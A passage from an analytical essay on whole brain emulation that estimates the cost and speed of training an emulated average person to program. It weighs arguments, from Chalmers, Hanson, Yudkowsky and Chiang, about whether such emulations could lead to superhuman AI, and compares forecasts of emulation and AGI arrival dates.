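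The estimate also implies a limit on the emulation's speed. At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to finish each step. With 20,000 chips, each has 4.3 million neurons to update, which takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, a step can last only 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for sending signals between chips. At ten times, it can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. The author concludes that about five times human speed is the most one could expect.

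Nobody has come near a speed-up of five with a network the size of a human brain. To reach it, the Fudan simulation would have to run at least 325 times faster, with more synapses and more complicated neurons. Schöfmann and colleagues report that modellers would like a speed-up of 100, partly to study learning, but so far they have managed less than 25, with a network about a millionth the size of a human brain.

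### The programming course

Suppose the shop manager's emulation takes a 2,000-hour programming course, about a year of full-time work. This might be enough for a junior programming job, though nobody knows how long she in particular would need.

A frozen emulation would know exactly as much Python after 2,000 hours as on the first morning.

An emulation with working plasticity can study for 8 hours a day and spend the rest of the day eating, resting and sleeping in some simulated form. The makers have to pay for all 24 hours:

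experienced days = 2,000 ÷ 8 = 250

calendar days = 250 ÷ 5 = 50

cost = 50 × 24 hours × $40,000 = $48 million

Each hour of study therefore costs $24,000. A highly skilled professional paid $200 an hour to take the same course would cost $400,000 in total. The 20,000 chips could instead run well over a thousand copies of a leading language model, which can already program.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they are.

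| Assumption | Calendar days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | $48 million |
| Chips cost $1 an hour | 50 | $24 million |
| The emulation needs 40,000 chips | 50 | $96 million |
| The emulation needs 120,000 chips | 50 | $288 million |
| It can concentrate for only 4 hours a day | 100 | $96 million |
| The course takes 5,000 hours | 125 | $120 million |
| The emulation runs only at human speed | 250 | $240 million |
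| It runs 65 times slower than life, like the Fudan network at its fastest | 16,250 (about 44 years) | $15.6 billion |

The effects of these changes multiply. An emulation that needed 120,000 chips and ran at human speed would cost $1.4 billion to train. Speed affects the cost most, because the makers rent the chips by the hour and a slow emulation needs them for longer.

The makers might try to save money by pausing the emulation whenever it wasn't studying. The course would then take 400 hours of running time and cost $16 million. But during sleep, people store much of what they learned while awake, and a faithful copy of the shop manager would presumably need sleep for this too.

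Plasticity also has to work throughout the course, and a small error in the slow rules might not show for months. To check that a set of rules stays stable for a year, the makers would have to run an emulation for a year of simulated time. At a speed-up of five, this would take 73 days and cost about $70 million, more than the course itself. They might have to repeat the test several times.

### Copying the trained emulation

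If the course succeeds, the makers need to pay for it only once. Everything the emulation has learned is in the numbers that describe its neurons and synapses, so the makers can save those numbers to a file and start a second emulation from it. The second emulation will be able to program from the start and will remember taking the course. A living person's knowledge is in tissue that nobody can read without destroying it, so every new human programmer has to learn from the beginning.

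The file would take up about 2 petabytes. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost $40,000 a month, as much as running the emulation for one hour. Training ten emulations separately would cost $480 million, while training one and copying it nine times would cost $48 million plus a little for storage. Each copy would still cost $40,000 an hour to run.

The makers can copy the whole trained emulation, but they can't copy its programming skill alone. They couldn't transfer the skill to an emulation of the shop's accountant, because his neurons don't correspond one by one to the shop manager's, so the changes her course made to her connections couldn't be reproduced in his brain. They also couldn't easily combine what two copies of the manager learned after they separated. If one copy learned to build databases and the other learned to build websites, many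 of the same synapses would have changed in both, perhaps in different directions.

Saved files also make it easier to recover from failure. If the emulation got badly stuck in the third month, its makers could go back to the end of the second and try a different teacher. They could also start several copies from the same point, teach each one differently, and keep whichever learned the most. No school can do this, because it can't return a pupil to how they were before a bad teacher. These methods would help the makers get the most out of the shop manager's aptitude.

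### What speed can't change

A faster emulation reaches any given level sooner on the calendar, but not after fewer hours of study. Suppose its skill grows with the number of study hours H according to a simple learning curve:

skill = M × (1 − e^(−H/1,000))

M is the highest level the emulation can reach. It reaches 86% of M after 2,000 hours and 98% after 4,000. If it runs five times faster, it gets through the first 2,000 hours in 50 days instead of 250. The speed-up can't raise M, because it doesn't appear in the formula.

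Real learning curves are less regular, and M depends partly on how long a person keeps studying. Many people stop learning long before they reach their limit because they have to earn a living. A sponsor with enough money could keep the shop manager's emulation studying for much longer than she would have studied herself. Ten years of its experience, perhaps enough for a degree, a doctorate and some practice, would take two calendar years and cost about $700 million. The evidence on aptitude suggests that the emulation would become a competent programmer first and an AI researcher later, if at all. Some problems require a person to hold more in mind at once than the shop manager can, and running her emulation faster wouldn't raise that limit.

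Speed is also less useful when the work depends on something outside the emulation. To an emulation running at five times human speed, a human teacher who speaks 150 words a minute would seem to speak 30, so it would have to learn mostly from text, recordings sped up fivefold, or an AI tutor. A program that takes ten minutes to run would seem to take fifty.

### Isolation and ageing

The slow speech of people outside would also make the emulation's life lonely. Over 50 calendar days it would live through more than eight months, and anyone it wrote to would seem to take five times as long to answer. Its makers could slow it to human speed for an hour of conversation in each of its days, which would add about eight calendar days and $8 million to the whole course. They could also run a second emulation to keep it company, but that would double the cost.

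There is no direct evidence about how an emulated person would cope, and the nearest evidence concerns the senses. Zanichelli and colleagues note that people develop functional deficits when they lose sensory input or movement, and that some researchers conclude an emulation would need constant interaction with a body and an environment to stay stable. Others reply that people can lose limbs, sight or hearing and remain themselves, so a fairly crude simulated body might be enough. For a programming course, the emulation would need at least working eyes and hands, a screen and a keyboard. It is also unclear whether it could stay motivated for eight months with little else in its life, since many people give up on courses under much better conditions.

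An emulation would age differently from a biological brain. Much of the decline in an old brain is physical, such as dying cells and damaged blood vessels, and an emulation would avoid this unless its makers modelled it. But some of the change may come from experience. Someone who has done things one way for forty years often finds it hard to learn another, and if the cause lies in the connections between neurons, a faithful copy would develop the same difficulty. This would hardly matter over 250 days, but an emulation running at five times normal speed would live through fifty years of experience in ten calendar years.

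Its makers could avoid the problem by starting a new copy for each job from the file they saved on the last day of the course. The shop manager's emulation would then begin every job as fresh as it was on that day, but it would not remember the programs it had written for earlier jobs.

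## Whether an emulation that cannot program leads to superhuman AI

Even after its programming course, the shop manager's emulation would probably be unable to do AI research. Other people might still use it to reach superhuman AI, for instance by experimenting on it, or by putting it to work and spending the earnings on research. Neither would require it to program.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers calls a method of making AI "extendible" if people can easily improve the method to get more intelligent systems. His argument from human-level to superhuman AI, leaving aside his exceptions for disasters and deliberate prevention, is as follows.

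1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produced it, we will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will produce superhuman AI.

By "soon" he means within decades. The second and third premises follow from his definition, so the argument depends on the first.

Machine learning fits the definition well, because engineers who have trained one system can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence every day, but it doesn't fit the definition because, as Chalmers points out, getting better at sex doesn't give people more intelligent children.

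Emulation has the same weakness as reproduction. A better scan or a better model of the neurons makes a faulty copy more intelligent by removing faults, but these improvements stop helping once the copy is as good as the original. A perfect emulation of the shop manager would have her median scores, and a more detailed scan would not raise them.

Chalmers therefore accepts that emulation on its own is not clearly a path to superhuman AI. He saves the argument by weakening the first premise, so that a method that can't be extended is good enough if it soon leads to one that can. He thinks emulation would probably do this. Emulations might do AI research, on fast hardware or in large clusters. Engineers might also modify them to be more intelligent, or learn from them how thinking works.

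Chalmers allows the creator of the first superhuman AI to be human or artificial, so the engineers who were building AI before the shop manager's emulation existed could do the extending. His argument requires a machine designer only at the next stage, when each superhuman system, rather than the shop manager's emulation, makes a better one.

The emulation's inability to program doesn't refute Chalmers, but it does affect how much credit the emulation deserves for superhuman AI. A route through the emulation matters only if superhuman AI arrives sooner than it would have otherwise. Suppose human engineers would have built superhuman AI through machine learning in twenty years without the emulation. If they still take twenty years with it, the emulation came first but didn't lead to superhuman AI.

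### Improving itself

The emulation of the shop manager can't rewrite its own model, so until it learns to do AI research, it can improve itself only by studying, as people do.

In a reply to his critics, Chalmers recalls a teacher in one of his audiences who applied Good's argument to education. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, causing a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects the brain's limits would stop it. He adds that if one teacher is 10% better than another, her pupils won't necessarily be 10% better at teaching.

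An emulation has the same limits as the brain it copies. The shop manager's emulation could study for decades and then tutor a fresh copy of itself. The copy might learn faster, but it would still have the same limits. Someone would have to change the model to raise them.

### Copying it and running it faster

Emulations can also contribute by sheer numbers. A simple formula gives the total effort that goes into AI research:

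R = H + q × N × s

R is the total research output, measured in human researchers. H is the number of human researchers, N is the number of copies of the emulation, and s is the speed-up. q is the research output of one copy at human speed, relative to that of one human researcher.

Suppose there are 10,000 human researchers and 1,000 copies, each running at five times human speed, which is about the most today's chips might allow. The value of q is 0 if the emulation can do nothing useful for AI research, might be 0.01 if it can't program but can label data and check a system's answers, and is 1 if it is a copy of a typical researcher.

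| q | Total effort with 1,000 copies | Copies needed to double the human effort | Hourly price at which a copy is as good value as a human researcher who costs $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | No number is enough | None |
| 0.01 | 10,050 | 200,000 | $5.70 |
| 1 | 15,000 | 2,000 | $570 |

At $40,000 an hour, one copy costs about $350 million a year, and all 1,000 cost about $350 billion. The price would have to fall 70-fold before even copies of real researchers were worth running for research, and 7,000-fold if q were 0.01.

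Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected a series of blog posts from 2008 about how quickly AI might improve itself. In one of them, Carl Shulman imagines a project that emulates its own engineers. Let A be the total researcher-years spent on improving emulations, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

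dA/dt = h × e

Because better designs need less hardware, e rises with A. As the emulated engineers learn, more of them fit on the same chips, so they learn faster. Shulman expected this loop to cause an intelligence explosion if the project had enough hardware to run millions of copies.

His equation assumes that every emulation is an engineer. With human researchers and a research output of q, it becomes

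dA/dt = H + q × h × e

If q is 0, cheaper emulations mean more copies of the shop manager but no more research, so the loop never starts. If q is 0.01, the loop starts late, because it takes 100 times as many copies to do as much research as copies of a real researcher would. That is about 6.6 doublings, so if falling costs let the number of copies double every year, the delay would be less than seven years.

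A similar argument concerns speed. Chalmers quotes an early essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, supposes that computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' work. If the designers are AIs that run on the computers they design, each doubling halves the time the next one takes, from two years to one, then to six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years if the laws of physics allowed it. But the shop manager's emulation doesn't design processors. It would run faster whenever people built faster processors, though people would take as long as before to build them.

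Chalmers suggests that speed and numbers alone might still produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. This would require a speed-up of about 158 million times. It would also require emulations of geniuses, since a few hundred copies of the shop manager running at that speed would only do five years of a shop manager's work in a second.

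### Ideas that more workers would not find

The formula treats a hundred workers with a research output of 0.01 each as equal to one good researcher. This is reasonable for labelling data, but less so for having ideas. Chalmers notes that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. It isn't obvious that a great many average people could together do what Turing did.

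The formula also leaves out how copies can hinder each other. A thousand copies of one person will tend to have the same ideas and miss the same things, at least until their experiences diverge. A beginner can even reduce total output if colleagues spend longer correcting her work than they would have spent doing it themselves. Chips running emulations are also unavailable for AI experiments.

More effort also does not always bring proportionally faster progress. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 forum post, considers how much work each doubling of an AI's software quality would take. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, a self-improving system grows at a steady rate, and if it takes more, growth slows. In the post's example, the world's AI researchers work for 80 years to build an AI that matches their combined ability. In its first year, the AI adds one more year's worth of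 progress, or about 1.25%. At that rate, it needs more than fifty years to double its quality, unless it gets more hardware.

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (The New Yorker, March 2021), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that human-level AI need not be able to produce anything better than itself. He imagined an AI as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster than a person for a year. This is like locking someone in a room for a century with only one programming task. Chiang doubted that the result would be a smarter AI, because that would take a research breakthrough, not just a lot of code. He also asked why a person with an IQ of 300 should know how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350.

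Chiang's programmer is much closer to AI research than the shop manager is. If Chiang is right, an emulation could learn to program and run very fast, and still not lead to superhuman AI.

Chiang thinks something like recursive self-improvement happens at the level of a whole civilisation, where people build on one another's discoveries. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that rejects his conclusion, largely agrees with him on this. A million copies of the shop manager would be a poor substitute for a civilisation, because they would all begin with the same knowledge and gaps. They could study different subjects, but they would all have the same aptitudes.

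*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, another reply to Chiang, objects to the size of his steps. Going from 300 to 350 at once may be too hard, but going from 300 to 301 sounds possible, and fifty such steps would be enough. However, fifty steps are enough only if they stay the same size. If each were half as large as the one before, they would add less than two points in total. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, although he expects small gains in ability to lead to much larger gains in what people can design.

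The same reply makes a better point about computing power. You can't attach a second brain to your own, but the makers of a machine learning model can give it as much computing power as they can afford. This often makes it more capable, even if nobody understands the resulting network. That is a good answer to Chiang for trained AI, but an emulation is like a person in this respect. If its makers double the number of chips, they can run it faster or run a second copy, but it won't be more intelligent. Chiang was writing about AI in general, but his argument works best for AI that copies a human brain.

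### Altering the model by trial and error

Engineers could also try to raise the limit of the emulation's abilities directly. They would start it from a saved file, alter something in the model, give it a reasoning test, and keep the alteration if the score went up. Every trial would start from the same file, so the emulation would never remember having taken the test before. It wouldn't need to be able to program, because the engineers would make and test the alterations.

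The engineers would probably alter whole groups of cells, since they couldn't test some 170 trillion synapses one at a time. For example, they might make one type of synapse learn slightly faster or add neurons to a region involved in working memory. A test lasting ten hours of the emulation's experience would take two hours at five times human speed and cost $80,000, so a thousand such tests would cost $80 million. But an alteration that raised a score in one afternoon might cause seizures or mania a month later. Running each altered emulation through a year of its experience would cost about $70 million, so the engineers could afford to check only the most promising alterations this way.

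In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that modifying an emulated brain would be difficult without superhuman intelligence. He described Hanson's world of emulations as "just more of the same but faster". But Hanson expected engineers to make emulations cheaper by several orders of magnitude, by trying one shortcut after another and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also upgrade it.

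Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably be far more detailed than they needed to be, so engineers could greatly reduce the computation required just by removing the excess. If so, a drop in the computation needed wouldn't be a sign that smarter emulations were coming. An event-driven simulator, for instance, needs less computation but doesn't change the emulated person. Yudkowsky's point would be stronger if engineers replaced a whole circuit with a shorter program that did the same job. They would then have to know what the circuit was for, and someone who knows that may also know how to improve it.

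Another reason the shop manager would be a poor choice for these experiments is that her intelligence is average. If the engineers started with one of the most intelligent people alive, a small improvement would be enough to produce superhuman AI. Even if the shop manager could program, engineers starting with her would first have to get through the upper half of the human range, and alterations that each worked alone might not work together.

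### Learning how the brain does it

Engineers could instead leave the emulation as it is and study it. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued, in response to Chalmers, that we would need complete knowledge of ourselves before we could design anything more intelligent. Chalmers replied that researchers could first build an emulation by brute force, then develop the theory by experimenting on it.

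An emulation would be much easier to experiment on than a living brain. Researchers could record every modelled neuron at once. They could also switch off a group of cells, see what changed, then restore a saved copy and try a different group.

Researchers could use what they learned from the emulation to build brain-inspired AI, which uses the brain's principles without copying a particular person's brain. Since they would have written this software and would understand at least some of it, they could keep improving it. Emulation, which cannot be extended itself, would then have led to a method that can be, as Chalmers hoped.

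For this purpose, the shop manager would be as good a subject as a programmer, and a better one for some questions. Researchers who wanted to know how a brain acquires a skill could save her emulation at the start and end of its programming course and compare every synapse. An expert programmer would have done most of that learning years before the scan. But the comparison would also show changes caused by everything else that happened to the emulation during those months, and nobody knows whether the changes that stored Python would reveal a general principle or just be a long list of small differences.

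If Byrnes is right that the makers must understand the brain's parts first, much of this knowledge will exist before there is an emulation to study. AI engineers could use it straight away, and might build something more capable than the shop manager before her emulation is switched on. In that case, the attempt to emulate her would have led to superhuman AI without any contribution from the emulation itself.

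### Doing other work

The emulation could also help indirectly, by doing work unrelated to AI. In *Emulations Go Foom*, a post from the 2008 debate, Hanson describes several projects racing to build the first emulation. One project starts selling copies once they cost well below the speed-adjusted wages of some profession, not necessarily programming, whose members are available for scanning.

For the shop manager, that point is a long way off. If employing her costs $60,000 a year, an emulation that did the work of five managers would be worth at most $300,000 a year, or about $34 an hour. At $40,000 an hour, it costs more than a thousand times that. Much of her job also involves shelves and customers, and running the emulation faster wouldn't speed up that work, so copies of office workers would probably sell first.

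Hanson explains why cheap emulations would make the economy grow faster in Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015). At present, investors get less and less out of each additional machine, because the number of workers who can use the machines grows slowly. A common textbook formula shows the effect:

output = K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is the stock of machines and buildings, and L is the amount of labour. Doubling K alone raises output by only 23%, while doubling both K and L doubles output. With emulations, labour can grow as fast as factories can make the computers to run them, so these diminishing returns disappear.

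None of this requires emulations that can program. An economy could grow by copying emulated clerks and bookkeepers while humans designed the computers and maintained the simulator.

Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson as saying that the economy would double every week to every month, instead of every 15 years, if a new transition followed the pattern of the previous two (the arrival of farming and of industry). He also says that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, which doesn't quite match, because it would give a doubling time of about three weeks to three months. Two past transitions are also very little to extrapolate from.

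In *Emulations Go Foom*, some of the growth comes from giving the fastest emulations priority work such as improving chips and emulation software. Copies of the shop manager couldn't do this. Factories might make more and more of the existing chips, but human designers would still have to design better ones. Hanson also expects the easy improvements to minds to come first and the rest to be very hard, even for a much richer society.

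A richer society could still spend more on AI research, including on computers for experiments. It might also have more people to do the research, because emulations would have taken over other jobs. But most of the people they replaced could not do AI research, for the same reasons as the shop manager.

Emulations could free up existing researchers' time by taking over the parts of their work that don't involve programming. *Why AI may not foom* points out that such savings are limited. If programmers spend 5% of their time looking through code, even a tool that made this instantaneous would speed them up by only about 5%.

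Suppose that 10,000 AI researchers spend 20% of their time on purchasing, recruitment and reports. Emulations that took over all of this work would raise the researchers' output by 25% (1 ÷ 0.8), as if 2,500 more researchers had joined. 400 copies running at five times human speed could do it. Each would contribute more than a copied researcher, but another 400 would add almost nothing, because no such work would be left. So q depends on which tasks still need doing. Laboratories can also hire human assistants for this work today, for a tiny fraction of the cost of an emulation.

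### The shop manager and the AI researcher

Much would be different if the makers had copied a leading AI researcher instead. The table compares the two emulations when first switched on.

| Route to superhuman AI | Emulation of the shop manager | Emulation of a leading AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| It improves itself | Closed, unless it first learns to do AI research | Open, but it would not know how to change its own brain |
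| Its makers copy it | Closed if q is 0, and slow if q is small | Open, once copies are cheap enough |
| Its makers run it faster | The same as copying, since speed multiplies q | Open, but experiments would not speed up with it |
| Engineers alter it by trial and error | Open, but longer because it starts from average ability | Open, and probably shorter |
| Engineers learn from it and build brain-inspired AI | Open | Open |
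| It does other work, which pays for research or frees people to do it | Open, but slowed because humans must design better chips | Open, and it might help to design the chips |

Because the shop manager's emulation cannot program, human engineers would have to do the design work on any route to superhuman AI. If they were already close to it through machine learning when her emulation started running, they might build it within a year or two without using the emulation. If they were far from it, they might study her emulation for decades before they learned enough to build something more intelligent.

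## What this means for forecasts of human-level AI

If the makers switched on the shop manager's emulation tomorrow, some forecasts of human-level AI would come true that day, while others might remain unresolved for decades. Forecasters use "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for machines of very different ability, and they disagree mainly about which people to compare the machine with.

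### One emulation, six definitions

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the main forecasts, written for RAND, an American research institute. It defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields.

Others use different thresholds for human-level AI. The research group AI Impacts surveys thousands of AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", and the Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts. On the website Metaculus, anyone can forecast the date of the "first general AI system". In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition that draws on how psychologists test human intelligence.

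| Definition | Deciding clause | Does the shop manager's emulation count? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's "AI" | At least as intelligent as an average human | Yes, just about |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | As versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult | Probably not, though it would come close |
| Metaculus's "first general AI system" | Solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, among other tests | No |
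| Sarma and colleagues' AGI | Does most economically valuable work at human level or better | No |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No |
| AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence | Outperforms humans at every task | No |

Only Metaculus tests programming directly. It also requires the system to pass for a human in a long conversation, which an emulation would have an excellent chance of doing. But the system must also correctly answer about 90% of exam questions in dozens of academic subjects, so the shop manager's emulation would still fail after its programming course.

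The first two definitions compare the machine with people in general. Most people can't program, so the shop manager is no worse than average at it. Her inability to program counts against her emulation only if the definition compares it with professionals, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does, or with the best person at each task.

Copying a better programmer wouldn't do much to meet the strictest definitions of human-level AI. An emulation of a leading AI researcher would easily meet Chalmers's definition, but it wouldn't be better than nine out of ten tax lawyers at tax law. No living person meets the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, so no faithful copy of one person could meet it when first switched on.

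A collection of emulations might meet a definition that requires an AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every office-based occupation. The makers would have to copy one outstanding person from each occupation and treat all the copies as one system. This would take hundreds of scans, and whoever judged the forecast would have to decide whether the result was one AI or many. The AI Impacts definition would still be hard to meet, because a copy of the best person at a task only equals that person, unless running faster counts as doing the task better.

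The choice of definition can move a forecast by almost 70 years. Sarma and colleagues report that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor", which they say also requires economic deployment. A year earlier the medians were 2060 and 2164, so the first moved 13 years closer and the second 48. Rewording a question without changing the definition can shift the answers by another ten to fifteen years.

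The shop manager's emulation would not settle either of those questions, and at $40,000 an hour it would be a particularly poor way to automate labour.

### Human-level and general

Yampolskiy explains why a faithful copy of a person will always fall short of the most demanding definitions of human-level AI. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. People are not general by this standard, and their abilities also vary, since only a tiny minority could do cutting-edge research in quantum physics.

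He borrows AI researcher Yann LeCun's example of something no human could learn. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If someone cut them and reconnected them in a random order, even a baby would never learn to see as well as other people. The brain's visual areas are wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture, so a human brain can't make full use of the scrambled signal, even though it contains the same information.

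Yampolskiy concludes that a truly general AI would already be superintelligent. In his terms, the arrival of human-level AI is a separate event from the arrival of AGI, and a brain emulation could only count as human-level AI.

He also suggests showing that a task is beyond human learning by estimating whether an average person would need more than 120 years, a generous limit on human life, to learn it. This test works less well for an emulation, which has no fixed lifespan and could study for two centuries if its makers paid for it. The emulation would still have other limits, such as how many digits it can hold in mind while multiplying.

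### Dates for a human emulation

There are few forecasts for emulation itself, and one of the best known needs correcting. Sarma and colleagues write that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave emulation about a 50% chance by 2064. The figure comes from a later paper by one of the two. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, gives a 50% chance before 2064 "if it ever arrives". (Large language models did most of the drafting of the RAND report, which may be how the date lost its condition and acquired the wrong source, although people checked the text afterwards.)

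Sandberg and Bostrom used a simpler method in their 2008 roadmap. They estimated how much computing power an emulation would need at each level of detail, then extended the trend in computer prices until a given budget could buy that much. A million dollars would buy enough for a network of simple spiking neurons in 2019 if the fast trend in supercomputers continued, or in 2042 if the slower trend in ordinary computers did. The corresponding years were 2033 and 2068 for a model with detailed electrical behaviour, and 2111 and 2201 for one that tracked single molecules.

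A billion-dollar project could start 11 or 19 years sooner, so it could afford the detailed electrical model in about 2022 or 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulating a human brain should be possible before mid-century if this level of detail was enough.

The earlier date has passed, and the optimistic trend behind it proved much too optimistic. The roadmap's detailed model needs 10²² operations a second, which would take about 150 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A billion dollars would buy that many only if each cost less than seven dollars. However, the detailed scenario that Zanichelli and colleagues worked out in 2025 needs about 700 times fewer operations than the roadmap's, which reduces the shortfall.

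Sandberg's later model adds the things that computer prices leave out. It assumes that an emulation needs enough hardware, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The emulation arrives when the last of the three does:

arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

Sandberg estimated the date of the first emulation by running a simulation 100,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run draws the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models, and a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars. It also draws a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to begin. Scanning succeeds about ten years after that, give or take ten, and the date for neuroscience is drawn from a much wider range. In one run, hardware might be ready in 2048, scanning in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055,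 so the first emulation would come in 2055, when the last of the three is ready.

He also tried different data on past computer prices and different curves for extending them.

| How computing gets cheaper | A quarter of successful runs by | Half by | Three-quarters by | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, with an eventual floor on costs | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
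| Older price data, with a floor | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential fall, no floor | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None, given enough time |

The median dates count only the runs in which emulation eventually arrives. In the main model, a fifth of the runs never produce an emulation (last column), so only about 40% of all runs have one by 2064 (half of the remaining 80%). With the older data, about 25% of all runs have one by 2059. Both figures assume that brains are computable and that the scan can be interpreted, because Sandberg could see no way to put a probability on either.

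In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a response to an earlier version of the model, Hanson objected to the floor. He found it very hard to believe that the cost of computing would stop falling within a few decades and never fall again, while still far above the cost of a biological brain. He also thought the budget for such a project should grow with the economy. The last row of the table removes the floor, but its median is later because it uses a single exponential curve fitted to the whole history of computing, which misses the faster progress since 2000. A forecaster who agrees with Hanson should therefore not assume that emulation will come sooner.

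Sandberg says his model largely combines his own guesses, and some of them now look doubtful. Hardware was the last thing to arrive in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in only 8%. But the model puts no limit on the money available for scanning, and the cost of a first human connectome is now the project's most daunting figure. If the 2025 estimates of computing are right, hardware should arrive last less often than he thought, and scanning more often.

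Schons starts by considering what data modellers lack. Based on cost trends and conversations with dozens of experts, he expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years of 2026. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

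He calls these budgets and dates optimistic. The date for a human emulation could slip by 20 to 50 years, to as late as the late 2090s, and the cost could be ten times higher. He also estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars, which is more than he budgets for the whole emulation, so he must be expecting costs to fall further before the late 2040s.

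Schons expects the first emulations to be generic and treats copying a particular person as a further, more speculative step, so that emulation would not be a copy of the shop manager either. A generic emulation might have normal human faculties but no occupation, so a forecaster would need to know what its makers had managed to teach it before deciding whether it was human-level. A faithful copy of the shop manager would come later than any of Schons's dates, and he doesn't say how much later.

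The 2026 memo *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, also the source of the $40,000-an-hour estimate, instead forecasts when emulation will arrive relative to trained AI. It predicts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and human emulation almost certainly after that. It estimates that even with help from superintelligent AI, the remaining work would take six months if everything went right the first time, and more realistically over a year.

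The memo and Schons differ more on dates than on the order of events. If AGI arrived in the early 2030s and emulation followed a year or two later, a human brain might be running on a computer more than a decade before Schons's optimistic date. But by then, machines would already be able to do the shop manager's job and most others.

### Trained AI learned to program first

An emulation of an ordinary person would start with ordinary human abilities and have to learn programming later, if it could. Machine learning has instead produced AI that can program but still lacks some ordinary human abilities.

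The research organisation METR measures this with a "time horizon". It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people a known length of time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tests cannot reliably measure anything longer. That is at least eight doublings in about three years. The shop manager's emulation would have a horizon close to zero on the same tasks.

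A model's ability to complete long test tasks doesn't prove that it speeds up real work. In a randomised trial with the tools of early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI, possibly because they were still learning how to use it. Sarma and colleagues point out that this study and others like it tested tools well behind the best available. They write that by early 2026, AI developers were reporting large gains in programming and machine learning research, while people still chose the research direction and came up with the new hypotheses.

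In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, held a workshop whose participants broadly agreed that the leading AI companies already used each generation of their systems to help build the next. Trained AI had therefore taken over part of an AI researcher's job, but the participants disagreed sharply about how far this could go and whether AI would ever take over the rest.

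Meanwhile, these systems remained worse than ordinary people at skills most people take for granted. A new shop assistant learns in a week where everything is kept and which customers like to chat, and still knows it a year later. Most AI systems do not change after training, so they depend on written notes or whatever fits into the current conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2025 that storing new long-term memories was the greatest weakness of the models they tested. A language model also cannot do physical work on its own, and robots are still far less adaptable than a teenager tidying a stockroom.

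Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 compared human abilities to a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, which flood first. Chess and theorem proving are in the foothills. Movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people are the peaks, which flood last. These abilities feel easy to people because evolution had so long to work on them. An emulation with a good enough body would have them from the start, while trained AI has been working towards them from the abilities lower down.

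AI became good at programming early partly because the web is full of code to learn from. A computer can also run a program and check whether it works, so developers can give a model millions of exercises and mark them automatically, which they can't do for a task like managing a shop and handling an angry customer.

Whether trained AI has already matched the average person, by Chalmers's definition, depends on how one combines its strengths and weaknesses. Suppose an AI is better than 99% of people at programming and exam questions, but better than only 5% at learning over months and at physical work. Its average rank is the 52nd percentile, slightly above the median person, so a forecaster who averages would say that human-level AI has arrived. One who looks at its weakest abilities would say that it is a long way off. The shop manager's emulation doesn't create this difficulty, because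 its abilities come in the same proportions as a person's.

### How AI that programs could bring emulation forward

Much of the work on emulation is programming. Software is already taking over the proofreading, and AI could also write faster simulators, search for the settings that make a model match a recording, and plan experiments.

AI that programs well might replace some experiments with simulations. To find the rules by which synapses change, researchers can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and then preserve and examine them, or they can simulate a synapse molecule by molecule. The memo estimates that with current methods a simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. AI that programs well might find better algorithms, which could reduce that cost.

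Other steps take as long as the chemistry takes, however clever the planner is. The memo sets out what scanning one human brain by expansion microscopy would involve:

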